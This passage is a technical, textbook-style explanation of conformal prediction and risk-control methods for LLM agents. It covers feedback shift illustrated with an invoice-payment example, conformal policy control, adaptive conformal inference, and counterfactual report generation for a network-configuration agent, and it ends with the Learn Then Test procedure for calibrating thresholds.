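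At a 5% risk target, Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with accepting or rejecting each chain as a whole. On arithmetic problems, CROP kept 97.2% of steps and the all-or-nothing rule kept 95.8%. On school word problems, the figures were 81.6% and 77.9%, with overlapping margins of error. These gains are modest. CROP can also meet its guarantee by keeping no steps, since an empty stretch contains no errors. Because CROP works on finished chains, it would suit an agent's written plan that has not yet been executed, as reviewing the later steps of a payment run is of little use once the money has left the account.

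## When the agent's actions change the data it meets

KnowNo's guarantee allows one step of a task to affect the next, but whole tasks still have to be exchangeable with the calibration tasks. An agent's own actions can break this assumption. The calibration cases were collected under one policy for choosing actions. If the invoice firm then deploys a policy that asks less often or pays sooner, suppliers may react, and the next request may arrive in a mailbox whose contents the old policy would never have produced. Statisticians call this *feedback covariate shift*, because the distribution of new cases depends on the data collected so far. The calibrated threshold is usually part of the policy, so changing the threshold can be enough to cause this shift.

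### A threshold that changes its own scores

Suppose the invoice assistant asks the owner whenever its prediction set holds more than one payment. After each question, the owner tells the supplier to put the invoice number in the subject line, which makes that supplier's next invoice easier to identify. A high threshold produces large sets, so the assistant asks often and more invoices arrive with the number in the subject line. If the threshold is low, the assistant rarely asks, and suppliers go back to leaving the number out.

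In an invented example, the 90th percentile of the right payments' scores settles at 0.90 − 0.5r, where r is the threshold in use. The scores are spread evenly from zero upwards, and the firm has so many cases that random variation has no effect. During calibration, the assistant asked about every payment, as it would with r = 1. The 90th percentile was therefore 0.40, and the firm sets its first threshold there. In each later round, it sets the threshold at the 90th percentile from the round before.

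| Round | Threshold | 90th percentile of the resulting scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.625 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.588 | 96% |

The firm followed the calibration procedure correctly, yet in the first round the set contains the right payment only about half the time. The next calibration errs in the opposite direction. After more rounds the threshold settles at 0.60, where the 90th percentile of the resulting scores is also 0.60. It settles because the percentile moves only half as far as the threshold. If the suppliers reacted strongly enough to move the percentile further than the threshold, each correction would be larger than the last, and recalibrating would make things worse.

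### Measured shifts

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the one who tested security pipelines) measured a loop of this kind in simulated robot arms in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. The robot's model turns a camera image and an instruction into movements. One of their controllers gives the model four wordings of the same instruction and measures how far the proposed movements differ, since rewording alone can change what the robot does. The robot carries out eight movements before it looks again and replans if the proposals agree, but only one if they disagree strongly. They set the threshold for strong disagreement using split conformal prediction on successful runs, with the aim that 10% of planning steps would exceed it.

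When the robot replanned on a fixed schedule, 15.6% of planning steps were above the threshold, compared with 33.3% when the adaptive controller ran. Disagreement makes the adaptive controller replan sooner, so its data contain many more steps from confusing moments. Suppose 80% of moments are calm and 20% are confusing, and that 5% of planning steps in calm moments and 30% in confusing ones are above the threshold. On a fixed schedule, the overall rate is 10%. A robot that replans four times as often in confusing moments takes half its planning steps there, so its overall rate is 17.5%, although no moment has become more confusing. In the actual runs, Li and colleagues saw the increase within every task, so a different mix of tasks does not explain it.

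The 15.6% rate also needs explaining, because no feedback was involved. The researchers calibrated on some of the benchmark's tasks and tested on others, and they left failed runs out of the calibration data. Either choice could have raised the rate. They still claim the 10% guarantee for a monitor that runs on a fixed schedule, which seems too generous given their own measurement. When the threshold came from a different suite of tasks, 39% of planning steps exceeded it and half of all episodes triggered an escalation. All these figures measure how often the monitor raised an alarm, rather than how often the agent failed a task.

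Li saw a much more severe drop when a security classifier moved to another dataset's traffic, although the classifier's own actions had not caused that shift. Coverage fell to zero in all 12 tests, even where the model's top choice was right for 78% of the traffic. This can happen when a model is very confident on its calibration data. If it gives nearly every right label there a probability of at least 0.98, the threshold ends up at about 0.02. On unfamiliar traffic, it may still rank the right label first but give it a probability of only 0.90. The label's score, which is one minus its probability, is then 0.10. That is above the threshold, so the set excludes the label.

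Between 96% and 100% of the sets in these tests were empty. An operator can notice this without knowing the right answers, and an agent that stops when its set is empty would at least fail visibly. A milder shift, like the one in the invoice example, may leave no obvious sign.

### Reweighting by a known policy ratio

An agent doesn't know how the world will respond to a new policy, but it can know exactly how its own choices will change. *Conformal Policy Control* uses this knowledge to estimate the new policy's average loss from records of a safe policy, whose average loss is already within the target. The new policy looks better but hasn't been used yet. The method weights each past case by the *likelihood ratio* of its action, which is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. If the ratio is 3, the new policy will take that action three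 times as often, so each past case with that action should count three times in the estimate.

Suppose the assistant has three possible responses to a payment request:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Ratio | New policy with a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner first | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 33% |
| Make an ordinary transfer | 18% | 50% | 2.8 | 60% |
| Make an instant transfer | 2% | 30% | 15 | 7% |

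A wrong payment counts as a loss of 1. Asking first never leads to a wrong payment, but 10% of ordinary transfers and 40% of instant transfers go wrong. The average loss is 2.6% under the safe policy and 17% under the new one. The firm's target is 10%, so it can't deploy the new policy as it is.

The method cuts the new policy's probability for each action to at most β times the safe policy's, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

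π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x)).

Here x is the situation, a is the action and β is the cap. The last column of the table shows the result for β = 2, which has an average loss of 8.7%. After rescaling, the final ratio can be larger than β, as it is for both kinds of transfer. A very small cap gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. The method can make the safe policy's actions more common, but it cannot introduce an action that the safe policy never takes.

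In practice, the firm doesn't know the failure rates and has to choose β from its records. Suppose it has 1,000 past cases under the safe policy: 800 questions, 180 ordinary transfers of which 18 went wrong, and 20 instant transfers of which 8 went wrong. With a cap of 2, each question gets a weight of 0.42 and each transfer a weight of 3.33. As in conformal risk control, the calculation adds an imaginary new case with the worst possible loss, and it gives this case the largest weight that any case could have. The estimate is

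(26 × 3.33 + 1 × 3.33) / (1,000 + 3.33) = 9.0%.

The firm starts with the smallest cap and raises it until the estimated loss exceeds the 10% target. The estimates for caps of 1, 2 and 3 are 6.7%, 9.0% and 10.1%, so it chooses 2. If it had instead estimated the loss for many caps and chosen the largest one with an estimate under 10%, it would have tended to pick a cap whose estimate was too low by chance.

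A language model can produce too many different outputs to rescale all their probabilities, so the deployed agent uses *rejection sampling*. It draws a proposed action from the new policy and keeps it with probability β · π_safe / π_new, or always if this is above 1. With a cap of 2, the assistant keeps every proposal to ask, 72% of the ordinary transfers and 13% of the instant ones. It draws again after each rejection, so it needs 1.7 draws per action on average. The agent has to reject a proposal before acting on it, since it can't draw again after sending the money.

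### What the policy guarantee assumes

The theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* bounds the expected loss by

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where α is the target, B is the largest possible loss and ε measures stability. Roughly, ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. If this is 2%, a 10% target becomes a bound of 11.8%. The theorem doesn't supply ε, so an operator who wants a number has to estimate it. It also requires exact weights, which become impractical to compute after several rounds with different policies because they involve every possible ordering of the past data. The experiments approximate them by treating all the earlier policies as one mixture, and they estimate the largest weight from a sample. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiments.

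A bigger restriction for agents is that the environment must be *stationary*, meaning that the same kinds of situation keep arising and the same action in the same situation keeps having the same distribution of consequences. In the loop with the subject lines, suppliers change their emails in response to the assistant's questions, so the situations change. Weights based only on the assistant's own action probabilities cannot correct for that.

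Long tasks are also a problem because, if the environment responds to actions by fixed rules, the ratio for a whole episode is the product of the ratios at its steps. With a ratio of 1.5 at each of 20 steps, the product is more than 3,300, so a cap on the whole-episode ratio would force the agent to stay very close to the safe policy. Computing the ratios also requires the probability of each action under both policies, which a firm that rents a model from a vendor may not have.

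*Conformal Policy Control* reports three main experiments, none with a tool-using agent. The first involves no change of policy and tests the paper's extension of conformal risk control to losses that can go up and down. GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered about 4,850 medical questions, and other model calls had split the answers into single claims and checked each against a reference answer. The method removed claims whose confidence was below a threshold, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Raising the threshold can increase this share. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, removing only the true ones raises it from 25% to 100%. On average over 25 random splits of the data, the method met targets from 0.5% to 10% and kept at least as many true claims as two older methods.

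The second experiment does change the policy. A program repeatedly chose which record to learn from next in datasets on robot arms, aircraft noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and made 10 further choices, with a limit of 20% on "infeasible" ones. The researchers assigned infeasibility artificially, so that the records the program rated most informative were also the most likely to be infeasible. The method kept to the limit while prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without any limit.

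In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, as a synthetic stand-in for designing biological molecules. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols were forbidden. Over 20 rounds of training for better designs, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80% without the method but stayed within the chosen limits with it. Limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a 60% failure rate is tolerable only when failures are easy to discard, and we can learn little from this result about how useful the new policy would still be under a 1% limit on wrong payments.

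### Estimated weights for outside shifts

If the shift comes from outside, the ratio isn't known in advance and has to be estimated. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) gives the example of a treatment study with calibration data from one hospital and new, older patients at another. The researchers can observe the new patients' ages before any outcomes, and use those ages to estimate how much each calibration case should count. At the invoice firm, if new suppliers made up 20% of the calibration requests and now make up 40%, each of their cases gets a weight of 2 and every other case a weight of 0.75. This works only if requests within each group are as difficult as before.

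These weights can also go out of date. For gradual drift, Avery and colleagues give older cases less weight and return to the standard treatment at every other step, which supplies fresh calibration data. An invoice firm using this method would have to run its old policy on half of all requests.

### A margin for the environment's reaction

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) allows the environment to react to the agent. In its main example, a car plans a route around a pedestrian whose path depends on how the car drives. The car has a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path and stays outside a radius r around it. Choosing the radius is circular, because it depends on how far the pedestrian deviates from the prediction, which depends on the car's route, which in turn depends on the radius. The method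 moves toward a suitable radius over repeated rounds.

1. Start with a radius wide enough to be safe.
2. Drive the planned route many times, and record the pedestrian's largest distance from the predicted path in each run. A conformal quantile of these distances, q, is a valid radius for this route.
3. Work out how much further the pedestrian could stray if the car switched to a new route, and add this margin to q.
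4. Plan the new route with the enlarged radius and return to step 2.

The margin in step 3 depends on the new route, which in turn depends on the new radius. One version of the method searches for a radius that is large enough for the route it leads to. A faster version assumes a known constant κ, such that changing the radius by one metre moves the pedestrian by at most κ metres. The new radius then has to satisfy

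r_new = q + κ · |r_new − r_old|.

If q is smaller than the old radius, the solution is (q + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ).

The same formula works for the invoice loop. The old threshold is 1, the measured 90th percentile is 0.40 and κ is 0.5, so the new threshold is 0.90/1.5 = 0.60. The firm then gets 90% coverage in the first round instead of 51%. The new threshold equals the stable value because the invented suppliers react exactly as strongly as κ allows. If the firm guessed a κ of 0.2, it would set the threshold at 0.50 and get 69% coverage, while a guess of 0.8 would give a threshold of 0.67 and larger sets than necessary.

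Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues guarantee safety in every round, without waiting for the process to settle. Their experiments aimed for 90% safety for the next plan, with 95% confidence over the calibration runs. Meeting this target with their formula requires at least 150 runs per round. With 1,000 runs, the formula sets q for about 94% coverage instead of 90%.

In the simulated car study, the radius shrank from its wide starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target. When the researchers recalibrated in each round but left out the safety margin, coverage of the pedestrian's path fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stabilised. A single calibration at the start gave a radius of about 0.54 and coverage close to zero.

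The other study, with one simulated quadcopter flying among five others, is less informative. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one round and to about 1 metre after five, and the quadcopter made more progress towards its goal. But all four methods under comparison avoided every collision, including the one that left out the margin. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they hardly reacted to changes in the route. The study also used a κ of 0.6, while the proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third. That the radius settled is therefore an experimental result in this case. (The safety proof for each round needs only κ below 1.)

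Finding κ is the hard part for a software agent. The theory assumes that small changes in the agent's actions cause at most proportionate changes in its surroundings. This is plausible for steering angles and walking speeds but much less so for emails, where changing one word can turn a supplier's "yes" into a "no". It also isn't clear how to measure the distance between two emails. The researchers suggest estimating the sensitivity from data when no proven bound is available, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate, and an estimate from a simulator includes the simulator's errors.

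### Coverage loss by total variation distance

A firm may prefer to keep its existing calibration and ask how much coverage it could lose if the data shifts. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and their colleagues answered this in 2023 using *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

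The simplest coverage bound assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution and the new case comes from another. For any fixed threshold, the probability that a score is at or below it differs between the two by at most d, which is by definition the total variation distance between the two score distributions. Averaged over calibration sets, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

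Suppose printers sent 60% of the requests in the calibration data, landlords 30% and new suppliers 10%, and the shares are now 45%, 25% and 30%. If nothing has changed within each group, the distance between the two mixes is half the sum of the differences, or (15 + 5 + 20)/2 = 20 percentage points. The guarantee therefore falls from 90% to 70%. Actual coverage may be much higher. If the new suppliers' invoices are as easy to identify as everyone else's, the score distribution hasn't changed and the 90% guarantee still holds.

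The general theorem covers cases that may depend on each other, and it lets the firm give some calibration cases more weight than others, for example the most recent ones. The firm has to fix these weights without looking at the data. Write S for the list of all scores, including the new one, and Sⁱ for the same list after the new case and calibration case i have changed places. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢ · d(S, Sⁱ),

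where wᵢ is the share of the total weight on case i. If the cases are exchangeable, changing places makes no difference to the distribution, and the loss is zero. More weight on recent cases may reduce the loss from drift, but the threshold then rests on fewer cases and varies more.

This bound works for small shifts but quickly becomes useless as they grow. In the three-action example, the distance between the safe policy and the policy with a cap of 2 is 47 percentage points, so if the firm knew only this distance, it could turn a 90% guarantee under the safe policy into only a 43% guarantee under the capped one. Reweighting does better because it uses the change in each action's probability as well as the overall size of the shift. Small changes also add up over a task. If an agent's choices at each of 20 steps differ from the old policy's by a distance of 2 points, the distance for the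 whole task can reach 33 points.

The firm also has to know the distance. To measure it for the scores, the firm needs new cases with known right answers, and if it has enough of those, it can simply recalibrate. The bound would not have helped in a failure like that of Li's classifiers. If coverage falls from 90% to zero, the distance must be at least 0.90, and at that distance the bound guarantees no coverage.

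### Adjusting after each error

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about where the data come from. It reacts to errors as they happen. The operator starts with a working miss rate α₁ and updates it after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size that the operator chooses. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the rate by half a percentage point. The set includes every candidate if the working rate falls to 0 or below, and is empty if the rate reaches 1 or more.

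These two extremes are what make the guarantee work. A set with every candidate can't miss, so the working rate must then go up, and an empty set always misses, so the rate must come down. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the average miss rate over T cases differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With γ = 0.05 and a starting rate of 10%, this bound is 19 percentage points after 100 cases and 1.9 points after 1,000. The proof holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an opponent chooses in response to the agent's earlier actions, so it also covers cases that the agent's own actions have changed.

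However, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate over time. An assistant could offer every payment in the mailbox for nine requests in a row and an empty set for the tenth. Its miss rate would be exactly 10%, but none of its sets would be useful. The update rule can produce this pattern. With a step size of 10, each success adds 1 to the working rate and each miss subtracts 9. Starting from 0.1, a success takes the rate to 1.1, so the next set is empty and misses. The rate drops to −7.9, and the assistant then offers every payment for eight requests until the rate is back at 0.1. The theorem allows a step this large, though nobody would choose it. Smaller steps give smoother behaviour, but the long-run average alone still doesn't show how reliable the next set is.

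Avery and colleagues build on a version by Zhang, Park and Simeone (2024) that adjusts an optimizer's safety margin instead of the size of a prediction set. The optimizer tries an action, such as a setting for a chemical process, only if its predicted safety clears the margin. The margin grows with a running total that rises after each violation and falls slowly otherwise. When the total is 0, the margin is zero; at 0.5 it is 0.67 standard deviations of the prediction, and at 0.9 it is 1.64. At 1, the optimizer can use only the actions known to be safe from the start. To keep violations at or below 10% over 100 steps, with an update rate of 1 and a starting total of zero, the rule aims for about 8.1%. It too guarantees only an average, so several of the permitted violations may occur close together.

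Both versions require feedback after each step on whether there was an error. Avery and colleagues lacked this feedback for part of their problem, because the outcome of a patient who receives a new drug doesn't show what the standard treatment would have done. The invoice firm usually finds out about a wrong payment, but perhaps only when the unpaid supplier complains a month later. Until then, the assistant either counts the payment as a success and acts slightly less cautiously, or leaves its working rate unchanged.

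## A worked case: predicting what a different instruction would have led to

Someone who instructs an agent sees only what that instruction led to, just as a patient in a drug trial sees only what happened on the treatment they were given. Suppose the operator of a mobile network types, "Run the cell with eight phones for 10 seconds at 5 megabits per second each, with proportional fair scheduling." Proportional fair scheduling favours phones whose signal is good at the moment, while *round-robin* scheduling gives each phone its turn. The agent configures the base station and reports long delays on two phones. The operator wonders whether round robin would have avoided them. Trying it now won't settle the question, because the phones have moved and the signals have changed.

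The operator is asking for a *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened in this same episode if one thing, here the prompt, had been different. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) describes a way to predict it called *conformal counterfactual generation*. The method returns a set of possible reports, with a guarantee on how often the set contains a good match for the report the operator would have received. *What If We Had Used a Different App?* (Hou, Cai and colleagues, 2024) had earlier put conformal error bars on network measurements for an operator who picks the control software directly. With an agent in between, a different prompt affects the network only by changing what the agent does.

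### The causal model

The method describes an episode with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that produce each variable from its causes and a noise term:

A = f_A(X, U_A)

Z = f_Z(A, U_Z)

Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y)

As before, X is the prompt, A the agent's actions, Z the environment's response and Y the report. The noise terms contain all the randomness. U_A is the LLM's random choices while it writes commands, U_Y is its random choices while it writes the report, and U_Z is the network conditions, such as where the phones are and how their signals fade. Once all three are fixed, the prompt determines everything else, so the counterfactual question has one exact answer. Keeping the same noise values, changing the prompt from X to X′ and working through the equations again gives that answer.

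A fresh run with the new prompt draws new noise, so it shows how round robin does on a different occasion, when the two slow phones might have had a good signal anyway.

### Gumbel-max sampling

An LLM writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler draws one. An ordinary sampler leaves no record of what it would have drawn if the probabilities had been different. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, replace it with a sampler that does, using the *Gumbel-max* method:

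1. For every token v, draw an independent noise value U_v from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail.
2. Choose the token with the largest value of log P_v + U_v, where P_v is the token's probability.

This picks each token v with probability exactly P_v, so the distribution of the agent's outputs doesn't change. But the noise is now separate from the probabilities, so the agent can reuse it with new probabilities.

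Suppose the prompt names no scheduler, and the LLM gives "proportional" a probability of 0.6 and "round" 0.4. The noise values are 0.2 and 0.5.

| Probabilities | Sum for "proportional" | Sum for "round" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original prompt) | −0.31 | −0.42 | proportional |
| 0.7 and 0.3 (one edit) | −0.16 | −0.70 | proportional |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (another edit) | −0.49 | −0.19 | round |

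If an edit makes the original choice more likely, as in the second row, the choice can't change. In general, a different token can be chosen only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. Chatzi and colleagues call this *counterfactual stability*. When the probability of "proportional" falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the choice may change, but it stays the same in 83% (0.5/0.6) of the cases where the noise originally led to "proportional". A fresh draw would give "proportional" only 50% of the time.

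Reusing the random seed isn't enough if part of the original output is now part of the input, because the random numbers no longer line up with the same positions. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the state of the random number generator at each position, which takes a few integers per token rather than one noise value for every token in the vocabulary. If nobody saved the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to draw noise values that fit the finished text.

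In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and had the model continue with the saved noise. The next sentence was identical, but then the plot changed, and Maeve's lost love came back. With fresh noise, the text differed after only a few words. In a larger test with questions from real chats and 4,000 altered answers, continuations with the saved noise were on average closer to the original text than those with fresh noise, for both models tested.

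So the replay keeps some of the original text, but a harmless edit can still change a lot, partly because the noise is tied to positions in the text. If an edit makes a sentence one token longer, every later token is sampled with the noise originally used for the token after it. The stability property can also fail when the sampler chooses only from the most likely tokens, as many deployed systems do, although the replayed texts stayed closer to the originals in that case too.

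### Is this the right counterfactual?

Preserving tokens doesn't always preserve their meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent had met a lion instead, option 2 might have been to face it. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely again, which would make a cautious agent more likely to act recklessly. KnowNo, the robot planner that labels its options A to E in random order, would have the same problem.

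Pona and colleagues first classify the action, for example as cautious or brave, and infer the noise at the level of these classes. They then pick an action in the new situation that fits the result. In a choice-based game and two writing tasks, this method kept the meaning more consistent than token-level replay did. It needs only samples from the LLM. The network agent is less prone to the problem because it writes its commands in a fixed format, where a scheduler's name means the same thing in every prompt.

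*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Many samplers produce the same probabilities but imply different answers to counterfactual questions. In the scheduler example, a sampler that chooses "proportional" 60% of the time before the edit and 50% after it could keep an original choice of "proportional" in anywhere from 17% to 83% of cases. Gumbel-max is at the top of this range. No amount of ordinary output from the LLM would show which figure is right.

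Beckers therefore treats the LLM's randomness as genuine, so the natural way to find out what it might have written is to run it again on the edited prompt. Stability is then an optional bias towards the original output. This bias is unhelpful for someone looking for a small prompt change that would have made a difference, which is close to what the network operator wants to know.

If an agent actually samples with Gumbel-max, though, the replay correctly shows what that program would have written. An operator who wants advice for next time may care more about the average over fresh draws. Beckers's argument also concerns only the LLM's noise, so one could rerun the LLM with fresh noise and still keep the network conditions of the original ten seconds.

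### The five steps

For one observed episode and one new prompt, Farzaneh and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. **Edit the prompt.** The operator replaces "proportional fair" with "round-robin", which gives X′.
2. **Infer the noise.** This step is called *abduction*. The agent saved U_A and U_Y when it wrote its commands and report. It never had access to U_Z, so the method estimates the network conditions from the commands A and the measurements Z.
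3. **Replay the agent.** The LLM reads X′ and writes new commands with the saved noise U_A.
4. **Run the simulator.** A computer model of the network takes the new commands and the estimated conditions, and produces the measurements that the network would have returned.
5. **Write the report.** The LLM reads the new prompt, the new commands and the simulated measurements, and writes a report with the saved noise U_Y.

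Steps 3 and 5 use the agent's real LLM and its real noise. The simulator in step 4 only approximates the network, because nobody can rerun the real ten seconds.

Step 2 uses *neural posterior estimation*. With a very large archive of simulated runs, each stored with the conditions that produced it, an engineer could estimate the conditions in a real run by looking up the conditions of simulated runs that had the same commands and similar measurements. Neural posterior estimation trains a neural network to do roughly this.

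To build the archive, Farzaneh and colleagues drew configurations at random, with 3 to 10 phones, either scheduler, 2 to 10 megabits per second per phone and 5 to 10 seconds of running time. For each configuration, they drew random conditions and ran the simulator. They then trained a small neural network, with three layers of 128 units, to give a high probability to the conditions that had produced each set of measurements. The trained network can handle any new episode without further simulation.

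The network outputs a probability distribution over conditions instead of a single best guess, because different conditions can produce the same measurements. For example, a phone may be slow because it is far from the mast or because it is behind a building, and the difference could matter under the other scheduler.

The conditions can be explicit quantities, such as positions, or just the simulator's random seed. The description of the training data mentions "independently sampled noise seeds", which is puzzling because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated runs, so a neural network would have no pattern to learn from them. The results below are much better than those of a method that ignores the original episode, so the network presumably learned about actual conditions rather than seeds.

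### How close the predictions came

For the experiments, GPT-4 wrote 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair had an original request and an edited version that changed at least one of four settings: the scheduler, the number of phones, the traffic and the duration. Llama 3 8B was the agent. The "real" network was a single 5G cell emulated in ns-3, a widely used network simulator. The simulator in step 4 was a simpler version of the same program, without rapid signal fading. Because the "real" network was also software, the researchers could rerun it with the edited prompt and the same random seed to get the true counterfactual.

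They compared the method with two kinds of fresh run, one on the emulated real network and one on the simpler simulator. Both used the edited prompt and no information from the original episode. The figures are averages over 100 test cases.

| Comparison with the true counterfactual | Five-step method | Fresh run, real network | Fresh run, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, mean absolute error | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
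| Delay, mean absolute error | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Throughput, correlation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Delay, correlation | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Error in share of time above 5 megabits per second | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Error in share of time above 15 milliseconds' delay | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The fresh run on the real network has a perfect model of the environment, but it does worse than the five-step method with its simplified simulator. In this setup, knowing the conditions of the original episode mattered more than having an exact model. This result depends on the quality of the simulator, and errors grew when the researchers made the simulator cruder.

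GPT-4 also compared the written reports. Given the true counterfactual report and the three candidates, it picked the five-step method's report as the closest match in 92% of cases. It picked the report from the fresh run on the real network in the other 8%, and never picked the one from the fresh run on the simulator. GPT-4 had to choose a winner even if all three candidates were wrong, so 92% is not the share of reports that were correct.

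The edits in this experiment state the new setting outright. An LLM that reads "round-robin" will probably write the same command whatever its noise, so the results are weak evidence of how well the replay of the agent works. A vaguer request such as "give video calls priority" would be a harder test. Farzaneh and colleagues also intend the method for different wordings of the same goal, but none of the 300 edits is a rewording.

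### From one report to a set

A single predicted report comes with no guarantee. The prediction sets for invoices were easy to build because the assistant could score every payment in the mailbox, but nobody can list every report that an LLM might write. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) solved this problem for ordinary text generation by drawing samples until the set was likely to contain an acceptable answer.

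If each sample had a 40% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, five samples would be enough for 90% coverage, since the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. In reality the chance is unknown and varies from prompt to prompt, so Quach and colleagues use past cases to calibrate when to stop sampling.

Farzaneh and colleagues apply this to counterfactual reports. For each new sample, they draw another set of network conditions from the distribution in step 2, run the simulator and let the LLM write a report. Three thresholds decide what happens to it:

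- The report enters the set only if its *quality* is at least λ₁. The quality score is the probability that the LLM gives to its own report, adjusted for length.
- It must also be different enough from the reports already in the set. Its *similarity* to each of them can be at most λ₂, measured by the longest sequence of words that two reports share in the same order.
- Sampling stops when the best quality score in the set reaches λ₃.

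With invented thresholds of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.70, a run could look like this:

| Sample | Quality | Highest similarity to the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | none yet | added |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | rejected for low quality |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | rejected as a near copy |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.50 | added, and sampling stops |

The operator receives two reports. If both describe shorter delays under round robin, the answer is fairly clear. A large set of reports that disagree suggests that the method can't determine what would have happened.

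Every sample uses the same saved noise U_A, so all the candidates share the same commands. The reports differ only because the estimated network conditions differ. A mistake that the simulator makes under all conditions would therefore appear in every report, and the set could be small and still wrong.

Quach and colleagues tested the original method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the LLM's probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those from taking the same number of samples for every prompt. The cap of 20 limits which miss rates the method can guarantee. If 15% of prompts have no acceptable answer among 20 samples, no thresholds can bring the miss rate down to 10%.

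### Testing one setting of the thresholds

The thresholds need calibration because the probability the LLM assigns to its own report is a poor guide to whether the report is right. Each calibration case consists of an episode, an edited prompt and the true counterfactual report. The loss is 1 if no report in the set matches the true one well enough, and 0 otherwise. In these experiments, another LLM judged whether a match was good enough. R(λ) is the probability that the loss is 1 on a new case with the three thresholds λ = (λ₁, λ₂, λ₃), and ε is the highest acceptable value of R.

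Split conformal prediction sets one threshold by sorting the calibration scores. This doesn't work for three thresholds that act together, because there is no single score to sort. Quach and colleagues therefore test each combination of thresholds using Learn Then Test, a framework that Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2021.

The test starts from the assumption that a setting is bad, meaning that its true miss rate is above ε. It then asks how surprising the calibration results would be. Suppose there are n = 150 calibration cases and ε is 10%. A setting that missed exactly 10% of the time would average 15 misses, and the actual number would follow a binomial distribution. If the setting missed N times, its p-value is the probability of seeing N misses or fewer:

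p = P(Binomial(150, 0.1) ≤ N).

| Misses in 150 cases | p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00012 |
| 4 | 0.00055 |
| 8 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 0.060 |

Let δ be the tolerated chance of approving a bad setting, here 5%. A setting then passes with eight misses and fails with nine. A setting whose true miss rate is above 10% is even less likely to have so few misses than one at exactly 10%, so the test wrongly approves any given bad setting at most 5% of the time.

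Eight misses in 150 is a rate of 5.3%, well below the 10% target. Split conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage only on average, would allow 14 misses.

### Testing many settings

An operator who wants small sets will try many combinations of thresholds. If 100 bad settings each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one passed. The actual tests are not independent because they share the same 150 cases, but trying many settings still makes it more likely that a bad one will pass.

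The *Bonferroni correction* splits δ equally among the settings, as the error budget is split among the steps of a task. With 100 settings, each has to pass at 0.0005. As the table shows, a setting may now have at most three misses in 150, a rate of 2%, and narrowly fails with four.

This makes it hard for good settings to pass. A setting with a true miss rate of 5%, half the permitted rate, has a 66% chance of passing when it is the only one tested, but about a 5% chance when 100 settings are tested with the correction.

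*Fixed-sequence testing* loses less. The operator orders the settings, most promising first, and tests each in turn at the full 5% until one fails. A bad setting can be approved only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%, so no correction is needed. But the order has to come from other data. If the operator sets aside 50 of the 150 cases to choose the order, 100 are left for the tests, and a setting passes only if it has at most four misses among them. Quach and colleagues split their data this way and test only the settings with the best trade-offs.

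With either procedure, the probability that no bad setting passes is at least 1 − δ. When that happens, every approved setting has a true miss rate of at most ε, so it doesn't matter which one the operator picks. Writing λ̂ for the chosen setting, the guarantee is

P(R(λ̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

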